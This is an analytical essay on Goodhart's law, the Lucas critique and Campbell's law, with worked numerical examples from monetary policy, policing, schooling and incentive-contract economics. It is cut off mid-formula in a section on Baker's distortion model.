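Goodhart stated his law in a paper for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975, after the surge in M3 and before the public targets. The published volumes contain two papers by him, *Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street* and *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first to refer to the law. The page numbers of the reprint support this. McIntyre (2000) places Goodhart's own statement of the law on page 96 of his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, where *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) fills pages 91 to 121.

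The paper opens with the reforms of 1971, and Goodhart calls the experience of operating them "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was writing about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income, that a government tries to use as a means of control. Strathern's later wording, about measures and targets, omits this relationship.

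In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) quotes Goodhart's more careful statement that past statistical relationships depended on the authorities' policy at the time, so they were not guaranteed to continue exactly if that policy changed. This is much easier to defend than the claim that such relationships generally tend to collapse, and it describes the mistake about lending ceilings very well.

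In *Goodhart's law*, a short retrospective article, Goodhart calls the famous version of his law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Countries that adopted money targets had chosen the aggregate with the most stable past link to national income. By 1975 many of these links between money and income had broken down, and he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that governments had chosen. Radix UK's *Big data* reports that he told an interviewer he was better known for this line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. He and Christopher Hennessy published a formal analysis in 2023, and Goodhart (2025) returned to the subject in *Goodhart's law*, written for an encyclopedia of central banking.

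The retrospective article makes a point that most popular versions omit, which is that authorities who have announced a target also want to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct to hit the number, or ignore banks' manipulation of it. The corset is partly an example, because it acted directly on deposits that counted towards M3 and could slow its growth without an equal effect on credit. Another possible example is "overfunding", in which the government sells the public more debt than it needs to cover its borrowing. Buyers pay out of their bank accounts, so M3 falls. In the Bank of England's *Some aspects of UK monetary policy*, one Governor defended the practice as a rational way to offset excessive demand for credit. He may have been right, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a central bank is restraining the economy or just improving its figures.

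### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976, and economists often mention the two together. Suppose that the state of the economy next year, *z*ₜ₊₁, depends on its present state, on the government's action *x*ₜ and on chance *ε*ₜ:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

An economist estimates the parameters *θ* from past data and then uses the equation to compare policies. Let *λ* stand for the rule by which the government chooses its actions. Lucas's objection is that *θ* itself depends on *λ*, because people take the government's rule into account when they decide what to do:

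*θ* = *θ*(*λ*)

A new policy therefore changes the equation that the economist is using to predict its effects.

Suppose, for example, that output rises above normal by half of any inflation that people did not expect. For years the government has let about half of each year's inflation persist into the next, and people have learned to expect this. An economist who studies the data will find that

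extra output = 0.5 × (this year's inflation) − 0.25 × (last year's inflation)

If the government holds inflation at 4 per cent, the equation gives 2 − 1 = 1 per cent of extra output every year, but the extra output will disappear once people expect 4 per cent inflation. The figure of 0.25 came from the old policy and changes when the policy does. The figure of 0.5, by assumption, describes how output responds to surprises under any policy, so it belongs to a *structural relationship*, one that stays the same when policy changes.

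Lucas offered a remedy as well as an explanation, since an economist who can identify the structural relationships may still be able to predict the effects of a new policy. Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique because it offers no such remedy. Goodhart holds that his law contains the core of the critique but is rather more general, since it also covers the authorities' behaviour.

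Lucas was concerned with changes in behaviour, but a statistical regularity can weaken under control even if nobody's behaviour changes. Goodhart does not mention this further difference between the two.

### Two ways to lose a correlation

Take the money equation again with *b* equal to 1 and interest rates left out. Let *m* and *y* be the deviations of money and income from their usual growth, so that

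*m* = *y* + *u*

where *u* is a random disturbance, unrelated to income. Variance measures how much a quantity fluctuates. Suppose that *y* has a variance of 4 and *u* a variance of 1. Money then has a variance of 5, and its correlation with income is 4/(√5 × √4) = 0.89. Anyone looking at these data would think money an excellent guide to income.

Now suppose that the central bank holds money close to a target, so that its variance falls to 0.25, and that income adjusts to the money available. The same equation can be rearranged as *y* = *m* − *u*. Income now has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25/(√0.25 × √1.25) = 0.45, half its earlier value, although the public's demand for money has not changed.

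Depositors might also start to move funds between assets, as they did after 1971. Suppose this adds a further disturbance with a variance of 3.

| | Variance of money | Variance of income | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 5 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Control | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Depositors shift funds, no control | 8 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Control, and depositors shift funds | 0.25 | 4.25 | 0.24 |

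Control lowers the correlation more than the shifts do, but it also makes income much steadier, as the central bank wanted. The policy fails only in the last row, where income fluctuates slightly more than if the bank had left money alone. A falling correlation is therefore poor evidence that a target has done harm, and the central bank has to look at income itself. The example assumes that money drives income once the bank controls it, which monetarists believed and many British officials doubted.

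The economist Noah Smith makes a similar point in his Noahpinion blog post *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013). He accepts a version of the law in which financial assets become unreliable indicators of economic trends once a government regulates them, and notes that this requires only that the policy works. He compares it to "Milton Friedman's thermostat". A good thermostat makes the boiler burn more fuel on cold days to keep the room at the same temperature, so someone who studied the records would find no correlation between fuel use and room temperature and might conclude that the boiler did nothing.

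Smith applied this to a proposal by Narayana Kocherlakota, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the Fed should set policy by the inflation forecasts implicit in market prices. Those prices reflect traders' guesses about what the Fed will do. If the Fed followed them mechanically, they would mostly reflect guesses about its intentions, which it knows better than the traders do. The prices would lose much of their value as a guide even if every trader were honest.

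### What broke the British relationship?

The 1970s were a bad time to test any economic relationship. The price of oil rose sharply from October 1973, inflation climbed, and property prices boomed and then crashed. Goodhart accepts that these events alone were likely to weaken such relationships somewhat.

In Britain, however, the oil shock came too late to have started the trouble, because the Deputy Governor was already explaining the failure of the M3 relationship in April 1973. Goodhart notes that M1, by contrast, stayed close over the next few years to what earlier research on incomes and interest rates would have predicted. M1 and M3 went through the same oil shock and inflation. They differed mainly in the interest-bearing deposits that only M3 included, which the banks had begun to compete for.

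The comparison suggests that the reforms of 1971 and the financial innovation that followed broke the old relationship. This fits the careful version of Goodhart's law well, since the relationship had depended on the old policy. It fits the famous version much less well, because M3 became unreliable when the authorities removed controls on banking, not because they tried to control M3 itself. The Bank was paying more attention to M3 than before, but had no public target for it. The corset and its removal are better evidence for the famous version, because the authorities acted on the measured deposits and business moved to places where it wasn't counted.

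McIntyre cites the explanation in *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a British reference book, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. Goodhart's law applies when they do so to escape a control. But some innovation would have happened under any policy, because technology or competition had made the new assets profitable. In that case the relationship would have decayed anyway, misleading even a central bank that only watched it.

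Goodhart's observation about the chosen aggregates is the most direct evidence for the famous version of his law, because it compares measures used for control with others. Selection could still explain part of the pattern. If a central bank picks the aggregate that has fitted past data best, some of that fit is probably luck, and the aggregate will tend to do worse later. But this effect alone should only bring its performance back towards that of the others, and Goodhart remembers the chosen aggregates doing worst. He gives no figures, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

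The British relationship may also not have collapsed as completely as it seemed to. Monetarists had predicted that rapid growth in money would lead to inflation after a long delay, and inflation passed 25 per cent in 1975, about two years after the surge in M3. The Deputy Governor had conceded that the old relationships might look more durable over a longer period. Goodhart replies that much of the increase in M3 was artificial, and that the oil shock and a policy of linking wages to prices also drove inflation up. The British figures are not enough to settle this, because all these things happened within a few years of one another.

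### The hand-washing objection

Some statistical regularities survive being used for control. If none did, public policy would hardly ever work. Noahpinion gives the example of hand-washing: people who wash their hands more often have less infectious disease. Governments used this relationship for control by requiring food workers to wash their hands and having schools teach the habit. Disease fell, and the relationship held. Noahpinion also gives the example of a petrol tax, which makes people drive less, as their response to other increases in the price of petrol would suggest.

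The objection refutes Goodhart's 1975 sentence if the sentence is read as a universal law. Washing removes germs no matter why the government encourages it, so the relationship between washing and infection is structural. A reader of Smith's post gave ice cream as a contrasting example, since people buy it on hot days but a government could not cool the weather by banning it. Smith agreed that the task is to find out which relationships are structural.

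A successful campaign could destroy the *correlation* between hand-washing and disease, which he says still holds. If everyone washed equally often, differences in washing could no longer explain who fell ill, and the correlation would vanish even though washing still prevented disease. As with the thermostat, only the causal effect would survive control.

A measure of hand-washing can become unreliable even when the relationship between hand-washing and disease is causal. Another reader objected that people would misreport hand-washing if the rewards were large enough. Smith replied that they already do, but that the misreporting is small compared with the real improvement. The reader answered that this could change with billions at stake and a figure that was easier to manipulate. Both may be right, because hand-washing would still prevent disease even if a hospital's records of it became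 worthless.

### Danielsson's corollary

Jón Daníelsson, a colleague of Goodhart's at the London School of Economics, extended the law to the models banks use to measure financial risk. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2001) drops Goodhart's "tend to" and claims that any statistical relationship will break down when a government uses it for policy. He adds a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

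Regulators at the time relied on a measure called value at risk. A bank's 99 per cent value at risk is the daily loss that it is expected to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 times a year. Banks estimate it from past prices. Daníelsson objects that, unlike a weather forecast, a risk forecast can alter what it predicts, because banks change their behaviour in response to it.

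He illustrates this with the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Many institutions used similar models and had similar risk limits, partly because of regulation. When prices became more volatile, the models showed that many institutions were over their limits at once, and they sold the same volatile assets. Their sales pushed prices down further and left few buyers. The models had assumed that traders would act as independently as they had in calmer years.

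The mechanism is plausible, but it does not depend on regulation. Daníelsson's other example is the stock market crash of 1987, when many investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell as prices fell. He says regulation played no direct part in that crash. The danger seems to come from many institutions acting on the same model, and regulation increases that danger if it leads more of them to do so.

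Some of the models also forecast poorly before any crisis. Daníelsson tested standard versions on market data from the 1990s. He divided the number of days on which losses exceeded the forecast by the expected number, so a good model would score close to 1. One widely used type scored between 0.37 and 2.18, depending on the asset and the amount of past data. These were ordinary forecasting errors, which would have remained even if regulators had stopped using the models.

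Traders can also game value at risk, because it depends on a single point in the range of possible losses. Suppose a bank's only position makes a small profit on most days and loses £50 million on one day in 200. The loss occurs on 0.5 per cent of days, and 99 per cent value at risk leaves out the worst 1 per cent, so the measure shows no loss. A trader under pressure to keep the figure low would have good reason to look for such positions.

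## Campbell: an indicator used for decisions corrupts itself and the process it monitors

Campbell wanted governments to experiment and measure more. His law comes from a paper on evaluation research, then a new American speciality that studied whether social programmes work. The law appears on page 49, after he has spent most of the paper explaining how to test programmes properly. He calls the problem the law describes one of the main obstacles to such testing.

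Campbell preferred experiments that assign people to a programme at random. His leading example was the New Jersey Negative Income Tax Experiment, and he liked to shock American audiences by calling it the greatest example of applied social science since the Russian Revolution. The experiment raised the incomes of some 600 poor families to between $3,000 and $4,000 a year for a family of four, while another 600 families received no support. It lasted three years and cost about $8 million, of which $5 million went on research. It found that a guaranteed income did not make employed poor people work less.

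When a policy applied to everyone at once, there was usually no proper comparison group, so Campbell used official records covering many years. For the British crackdown on drink-driving in 1967, he compared the figures for weekend nights and commuting hours. He says the effect was so strong that any method of analysis would have shown it.

A comparison over time works only if the figures keep the same meaning. Campbell noted that new administrations tended to change the record-keeping when they started new programmes, which often made the results impossible to interpret. People with any discretion could also use it to soften the effect of a change. When Romania restricted abortion in October 1966, stillbirths rose immediately, and he had no doubt that many of them replaced abortions that were now illegal. There were too few such stillbirths to prevent a sharp rise in births, so the figures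 still showed the policy's effect. But his methods would fail if programmes regularly corrupted the records he used to judge them.

### Two laws in one sentence

Campbell compares indicators such as the unemployment rate and the cost-of-living index to votes, because governments regularly base decisions on them. The more a government uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he writes, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

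Campbell introduces the sentence as "pessimistic laws" and then illustrates "these two laws", though later writers usually call it Campbell's law, in the singular. One law is about corruption of the indicator, and the other is about corruption of the work it monitors. A police force that leaves complaints out of its records corrupts the crime figures, though it may go on policing as before. The Soviet factories could report their tonnage accurately and still produce the wrong goods.

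An indicator can also lose its value even if every entry is accurate. If a teacher drills a class on the exact questions in an arithmetic test, the marks correctly record how many questions the pupils got right but no longer show how well they can do arithmetic.

Campbell's sentence is more limited than its reputation suggests. In the first half, he predicts pressure to corrupt the indicator, which good safeguards might resist. In both halves, he describes a tendency that grows with use, without a point at which the indicator suddenly becomes worthless. He does not say that the harm exceeds the benefit of using the indicator. He also made both claims at first only for "the U.S. scene", before he turned to the Soviet evidence.

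### Votes, burglaries and crime reports

People in Chicago distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, even though elections had elaborate precautions to keep them honest and the census had only a few, which were easy to evade. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had reason to tamper with them. Politicians had made almost no use of the census until recently. For decades they had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each one.

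This case supports the first law and is one of the few in the paper to compare an indicator people used with one they did not. But it compares only the reputations of the two counts, because Campbell doesn't estimate the error in either. He also notes that the census missed many young black men, so an indicator can be wrong even when nobody has much reason to corrupt it.

Campbell's next case, taken from Jerome Skolnick's *Justice without Trial* (1966), is police clearance rates, the proportion of recorded crimes that a force solves. Some departments came under strong pressure when their rate was low. The simplest way to raise it was to leave a complaint out of the records, or to delay recording it until the crime was solved. This was hard to detect because nobody else kept a record of the complaints.

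Another method used plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment. A burglar caught in the act could get a shorter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

Suppose a police force has recorded 1,000 burglaries and solved 200, a clearance rate of 20 per cent. It can raise the rate to 25 per cent without catching anyone new, either by dropping 200 unsolved burglaries from its records (200/800) or by getting burglars already in custody to confess to another 50 (250/1,000).

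The missing complaints support the first law. The confessions support both laws, because they also change what the courts do. A burglar who admits to twenty crimes may serve less time than one who admits to two, and if his confessions are false, the police stop looking for the people who committed the other crimes. Skolnick's account makes the mechanism convincing, but Campbell does not say how many of the burglaries were cleared by false confessions.

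Campbell considers it well documented that the main effect of President Nixon's campaign against crime was to corrupt the crime figures. Police left crimes unrecorded or put them in less serious categories. He cites three reports from 1972, including a conference paper by David Seidman and Michael Couzens on police misreporting and an article about the downgrading of crimes in Baltimore.

This again supports the first law, and it should worry an evaluator most, because the campaign affected the figures people would use to judge it. Even if crime had fallen, the police records could not have shown by how much. Evidence of misreporting proves that the official improvement was overstated, but not that there was no improvement. Determining whether crime fell would take a measure the police did not control, such as a survey asking people whether they had been victims of crime.

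### The Texarkana contractors

Campbell considered a school experiment in Texarkana a very clear example of his law. Private contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction to give extra help to children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors were teaching pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

The contractors replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as higher scores on that test. The reply is weak, but a contractor can fulfil a contract that defines success only by a score without doing what the school wanted. Most people still thought the conduct scandalous. Campbell says people still disagreed about whether it was acceptable for teachers to practise similar questions from other tests.

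The case supports both laws. The scores no longer showed what the children had learned in general, and the children spent lessons memorising answers when they could have been learning to read or calculate. Campbell still thought tests might be good indicators of achievement when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the goal of teaching.

He also reports rumours of less obvious tricks in other programmes for disadvantaged children. Staff could give the first test under bad conditions so that scores started low. They could also limit the programme to children with the lowest scores and benefit from *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme on a second test. Some children score badly only because they were ill or unlucky that day, and they will usually do better next time without any help.

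Under simple assumptions, and without any teaching,

expected second score − average = *r* × (first score − average)

where *r* is the reliability of the test, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for a perfect measure. If *r* is 0.8 and the chosen children score 20 points below average, they should score only 16 points below average on the second test. A contractor paid for gains would earn money for four points that he had done nothing to produce.

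The same error can make a good programme look bad. Campbell argues that this happened in the main evaluation of Head Start, the American preschool programme, because the comparison children came from a more advantaged population. The evaluators' statistical adjustments corrected only part of this difference, and the remainder made the programme look harmful. The error can bias results in either direction without anyone cheating. An apparent gain on a rewarded test may therefore come from teaching, gaming or the selection of pupils, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

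### The body count

Early in the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese commanders gave estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could check and few believed. Officials under Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, tried to replace these estimates with a more cautious figure, the body count, which included only the dead whom the enemy had left on the battlefield. It would miss many casualties, but in principle someone could verify it.

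The army then began to use the count to judge individual battalions and other units. According to Campbell, this gave soldiers a new goal, "that of having bodies to count", which competed with older goals such as gaining territory. Senior officers passed the pressure down to field commanders. Men and women of many ages took part in the guerrilla war, so it was often unclear who was an enemy. Campbell explains the My Lai massacre this way, writing that Lieutenant William Calley was "merely engaged in getting bodies to count" for a weekly report.

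He treats the case as support for both laws, since the count became less accurate and the conduct of the war worsened. The case also shows the limits of improving a measure. Officials had chosen the body count because it was more conservative and easier to verify than the old estimates, but rewarding it gave soldiers a reason to produce bodies.

Campbell's explanation of My Lai goes much further than his evidence. He cites no testimony that Calley was thinking of the report, and he does not compare units that faced different amounts of pressure. Soldiers also kill civilians out of revenge or fear, or because they believe they have orders to. The body count may have made such killings easier to tolerate or conceal even if it did not cause this one, and the pressure would not have excused it in either case.

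### What the anecdotes can support

Campbell says that he takes this evidence seriously "although it is predominantly anecdotal". He had just criticised evaluations at length for poor comparisons, and he estimated that perhaps 90 per cent of the money spent on evaluating programmes in the 1960s had been wasted. His own cases are weak by those standards, because most describe what people did under pressure without showing what similar people did without it.

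The cases show how both the indicator and the process it monitors become corrupted. The wording of the laws also implies that corruption increases steadily with use, which the cases do not establish. Showing that would require following the same indicator as the stakes rose, or comparing places that attached different stakes to it. The cases also come largely from scandals and critical studies, which leave out indicators that attracted no attention because they worked well.

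Campbell himself gives one such exception, the cost-of-living index. He says that it already plays a regular part in government decisions and that it seems "relatively immune to distortion". If he is right on both points, heavy use does not always corrupt an indicator. The first law can still hold, because it is about pressures, but its practical importance then depends on why some indicators resist them.

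### Checks, rivals and witnesses

Campbell therefore proposed studying the institutions behind the cost-of-living index and the census. He also wanted to learn from how corruption had been discovered. An outside evaluator discovered what the Texarkana contractors were doing. The teachers' union monitored a later experiment with paid contractors in Seattle. The union presumably had its own reasons to look for faults in outsiders who might replace its members, which made it useful as a monitor but not neutral.

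The American agencies most committed to evaluation had an official policy that every programme should have an independent evaluator, but Campbell thought it was failing. Outside evaluators often did not know what had happened inside a programme. They arrived too late to arrange a good comparison, they quarrelled with the staff, and their measures had little to do with local goals. He pointed out that in ordinary science the person who designs an experiment also reads the meter. Scientists are hardly neutral about their own results, and he suspected that science stayed fairly objective mainly because others could repeat the work.

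He drew several proposals from this comparison:

- Governments should split a large evaluation into two or more contracts, so that separate teams study the same question.
- Programme staff should have money for their own evaluation and argue for it against an external one. The outsider might only need to audit their records, as a financial auditor does.
- Evaluators should release their data for others to reanalyse, and sponsors should invite members of the research team to write minority reports.

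These proposals rely on disagreement to expose mistakes. They cost more than a single study, and they help only if the rivals have different interests or information. Two teams that rely on the same police force's incomplete records will probably make the same mistake.

Campbell also recommended using several indicators and treating all of them as imperfect, though he acknowledged that Ridgway doubted this would help. Another safeguard was what he called qualitative knowledge, the observations of people who know a programme at first hand. In a school these include parents whose older children attended before a reform, teachers who have worked elsewhere, and the pupils. If their accounts contradict the numbers, he says, the evaluator should treat the numbers as suspect until she understands why, though either could be wrong. Laboratory scientists often discover a broken meter in the same way,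 because its readings make no sense given everything else they know.

He did not want such testimony to replace measurement. He criticised a plan to send five anthropologists to study one city's schools for five years, because they would arrive after the reform had begun and would not study a comparable city without the reform. He also expected the laws to apply to opinion surveys once governments based decisions on them. He thought local organisations would campaign for particular answers, and some would find an equivalent of stuffing the ballot box. First-hand accounts are probably more reliable before funding depends on them.

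Some of Campbell's advice was about reducing the pressure on administrators. They feared evaluation because they could lose their budget after a bad result, and to win funding they had usually promised more than any programme could deliver. Campbell suggested that they justify a programme by the seriousness of the problem and promise to try something else if it failed. An administrator could then admit failure without losing the money. Phillip Shaver and Graham Staines objected in 1971 that reforms need leaders who believe in them, because a programme suffers when its leader is half-hearted. Campbell conceded that he had no full answer.

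### Why he refused to evaluate individuals

Campbell wanted evaluators to refuse to do "ad hominem research", his term for using their methods to judge particular people. He thought they should compare ways of teaching or of paying welfare, rather than rate teachers, administrators, students or welfare recipients. He even wanted them to remove questions about a supervisor's efficiency from their surveys.

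Campbell gives three reasons for the refusal. A finding about one administrator is of little use elsewhere, whereas other towns can adopt a successful programme. He also thinks the refusal is morally right. Finally, he admits that it is partly cowardice, because staff and clients can sabotage an evaluation and will try to if it threatens their careers.

He makes this recommendation just before he states the two laws, but it follows from them. Suppose a school tries a new reading course and tests the pupils. If the school uses the results only to decide whether to keep the course, a teacher has little to gain from false scores and may herself want to know whether the course works. If the school also uses them to decide whether she keeps her job, she has a strong reason to raise the scores, and she controls much of what produces them. The first law predicts that the scores will become less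 reliable, and the second that her teaching will suffer. The school can then no longer tell whether the course or the pressure on the teacher raised the scores.

The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, considers this warning useful for policymakers who want to link teacher evaluations directly to test scores. But evaluating programmes is difficult to separate from evaluating people. Campbell observed that in American politics an evaluation of a programme becomes an evaluation of the agency and its directors. Austin later argued that staff may also doubt that the figures will never be used against them. And the refusal does not help an employer who must decide whom to promote.

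### Who stated it first

Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell has a better claim than Goodhart to having come first, since versions of Campbell's idea go back to 1969. The best-known version of Campbell's paper appeared in the journal *Evaluation and Program Planning* in 1979, four years after Goodhart spoke in Sydney.

That year Campbell published "Reforms as Experiments", which already discussed how changes in record-keeping could spoil an indicator. He developed his ideas in a 1971 talk, "Methods for an Experimenting Society", which he gave in April and September. The 1976 paper cites this talk for the comparison between indicators and votes. He spoke at Visegrád in May 1974, and Minton's web page of research notes, *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, reports another presentation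 that October.

The 1976 text does not show exactly when Campbell first wrote the famous sentence. He describes it as a version of the Visegrád paper, but it cites papers from a September 1974 seminar, so he must have revised it after May. However, its reference list dates one of his own articles "probably 1975", which suggests that he wrote much of the text before that article came out. Campbell probably stated the idea before July 1975, though the printed wording may be somewhat later than his talk.

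Writers who have considered who noticed the problem first mostly lean towards Campbell, with varying confidence. Manheim says Campbell noticed it first and Goodhart noticed it independently. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say only that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* calls Goodhart's priority disputed and points to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about the unintended consequences of purposeful action in 1936.

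Jerome Ravetz also has a claim to priority. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), he discussed how people can game a system when a task's goals are complex or subtle, with skilled workers pursuing their own aims at the expense of the task. However, he did not formulate a law about indicators, and Ridgway had already noted in 1956 that people adapt to performance measures.

Campbell was probably the first to make the general claim that using an indicator for decisions tends to corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. Goodhart made a different claim, and nothing in Campbell's paper anticipates Goodhart's analysis of money.

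### Where the three accounts part

| | Kerr | Goodhart | Campbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | The reward system, which produces behaviour the rewarder did not hope for | A statistical relationship that the authorities want to use for control | The indicator, and the work it is supposed to monitor |
| Who acts | People who seek the rewards | Banks, firms and savers, and sometimes the authorities themselves | People who do the work or keep the records, and sometimes their clients |
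| Is dishonesty necessary? | No | No | No, though several of his cases involve it |
| Would a better measure cure it? | Often, if the rewards follow it | Only if its link to the goal survives the change of policy | Partly, but it would need safeguards and might become corrupt in turn |

The table leaves three questions on which these writers and later theorists disagree.

Campbell's laws leave open whether pressure on a measure usually does net harm. Kerr's examples can suggest that it does, but he thought better rewards would bring better behaviour. *Campbell's Law is like Campbell's Soup* (Nonpartisan Education Review, 2013), an article in favour of school testing, argues that abolishing external tests would only hide the problem. It says most teachers in surveys report overwhelming pressure to give high grades and to promote pupils who have not earned it. Grades are also indicators that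 schools use for decisions, so this pressure fits Campbell's laws well. This does not show that tests do less harm than grades, but it means critics of a target have to compare that target with whatever would replace it.

A measure may fail even when nobody games it. Kerr and Campbell mostly describe people who respond to a reward or a threat, but Goodhart's savers and companies were mostly not trying to affect the official total. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished several ways in which a measure can fail when people rely on it too heavily. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a condition that does not refer to anyone's motives. They prove that the outcome depends critically on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and especially on how often very large gaps occur.

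To prevent this, Kerr would change the rewards, and Campbell would add rival observers and avoid evaluating individuals. According to the Fordham Institute, the testing expert Daniel Koretz considers incomplete measurement of the desired outcomes a primary cause of Campbell's law, which suggests measuring more of those outcomes. Manheim gives four causes of failure: unsuitable data, imperfect correlation between measure and goal, incentives that misuse a correlation, and confusion about the goal itself. Better data could help with the first two, and a weaker incentive might do more for the third, but no measure can help with the fourth until the organisation decides what it wants.

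## Incentive economics: how strongly to reward an imperfect measure

Most measures are imperfect, and an employer who refused to reward any of them might get very little work done. Economists who study incentives therefore weigh the useful effort a reward brings against the distortion it causes, meaning the effort it wastes or misdirects. The employer has to decide how large the reward should be, and sometimes it is best to offer none.

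### The principal and the agent

Economists call the person who wants work done the *principal* and the person who does it the *agent*. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) describes the *principal-agent problem* as how to motivate workers, usually by paying for performance, when a contract cannot specify their actions directly. For example, a shop owner who is away all day can see the takings but not how her assistant treated the customers. A flat wage gives him no financial reason to try harder. A share of the takings does, but it also makes his income depend on things he can't control, such as the weather, so if he dislikes risk she will have to pay him more on average.

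The older theory dealt only with this trade-off between effort and risk. Pay is a salary plus a share *b* of output, and the best share is

*b*\* = 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c″*)

where *r* is how much the agent dislikes risk, *σ*² is the variance of the luck in his output, and *c″* is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If he does not mind risk, *r* is zero and he should keep the whole of each extra pound he produces, perhaps after paying the principal a fixed fee for the job.

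This model cannot describe an insurer that rewards its clerks for avoiding complaints, because its "output" means everything the principal cares about except wages. The American economist Robert Gibbons used Kerr's article to explain what was missing. Gibbons (1998), in *Incentives in Organizations*, wrote that newer models of objective measurement "sharpen Kerr's argument". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admitted to "continuing embarrassment" that the classic model could not even express Kerr's title. He used only two of Kerr's four causes, fascination with objective criteria and emphasis on visible behaviour. Both concern what an employer can observe or count, which is also the subject of the newer models.

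### When a flat wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. The standard theory supported paying by scores because it modelled an agent, here the teacher, with only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom added other tasks to the model, so that effort on one could reduce effort on another.

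Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result is about a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and without that attention the job is worth nothing to her. They prove that she should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk.

Suppose the builder is content to work ten hours a week without a bonus and does not mind how he divides them between care and speed. A week's work is worth £20 times the hours he spends on care times the hours he spends on speed. On a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for five hours of each, and the work is worth 20 × 5 × 5 = £500. If she adds a bonus for speed, however small, he earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care. He stops taking care, and the work is worth nothing however many hours he puts in. This is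 a reversal, because the measure improves while the goal suffers.

The proof depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the builder treats hours of care and hours of speed as interchangeable, so a tiny bonus moves all his attention to what it rewards. A real builder with some pride in his work would probably cut only a few corners. The second is that he will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. If he would do nothing for a fixed wage, the homeowner could not get five hours of care by asking for them.

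A more general result does without the first assumption. If the measured and unmeasured tasks compete only partly, then, leaving risk aside,

best rate = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

where *B*₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose that another unit of basic skills is worth 10, another unit of creative thinking is worth 12, and each unit of the first displaces half a unit of the second. The best rate is then 10 − 6 = 4. If creative thinking is worth 20, the best rate is zero.

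If it is worth more than 20, the formula gives a negative rate, and the school would pay teachers to lower test scores. Teachers could do that without any effort, so the sensible rate is again zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. But if teaching children to read makes it easier to teach them to argue, *d* is negative and the school should reward reading at more than 10. The two sides in the dispute over test scores could therefore agree about how teachers respond to money and still disagree about *d*.

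Holmstrom and Milgrom had some evidence from actual contracts. Bonuses and penalties for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but surprisingly rare in home renovation, although delays can be very disruptive for a family. They suggest that rewarding speed is less dangerous in commercial construction because buyers can specify and check quality. They also acknowledge that homeowners may forgo these incentives for another reason. Homeowners often change the design during the work, which would make any agreed deadline meaningless.

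Their other evidence comes from Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's studies of American electronics firms. Some firms used their own sales staff in one district and independent representatives in another. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. This fits the theory that firms need weak incentives where measurement is poor and can keep them weak more easily with employees. But these correlations do not show what would have happened if a firm had paid its sales staff differently.

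### A formula for the best rate

Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. In Gibbons's simple version of the model, one can calculate the loss from distortion exactly.

The agent can do several things, and his acts form a vector **a**, which is a list of how much he does of each. A second list, **f**, gives the value of each act to the principal, and a third, **g**, gives the effect of each act on the measure. With two acts, and leaving luck aside,

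value = **f**·**a** = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂

measure = **g**·**a** = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂

Pay is a fixed sum plus *b* times the measure. The agent's effort costs him half of |**a**|², where |**a**|² = *a*₁² + *a*₂², so each further unit of an act is more burdensome than the last. He does more of each act until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives

**a** = *b***g**

The agent responds only to **g**. The principal's values, **f**, have no influence on what he does. The net value of the arrangement is the value of his acts minus the cost of his effort:

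net value = *b*(**f**·**g**) − ½*b*²|**g**|²

The first term rises in proportion to *b* and the second in proportion to its square, so the cost eventually overtakes the gain. Net value is highest at

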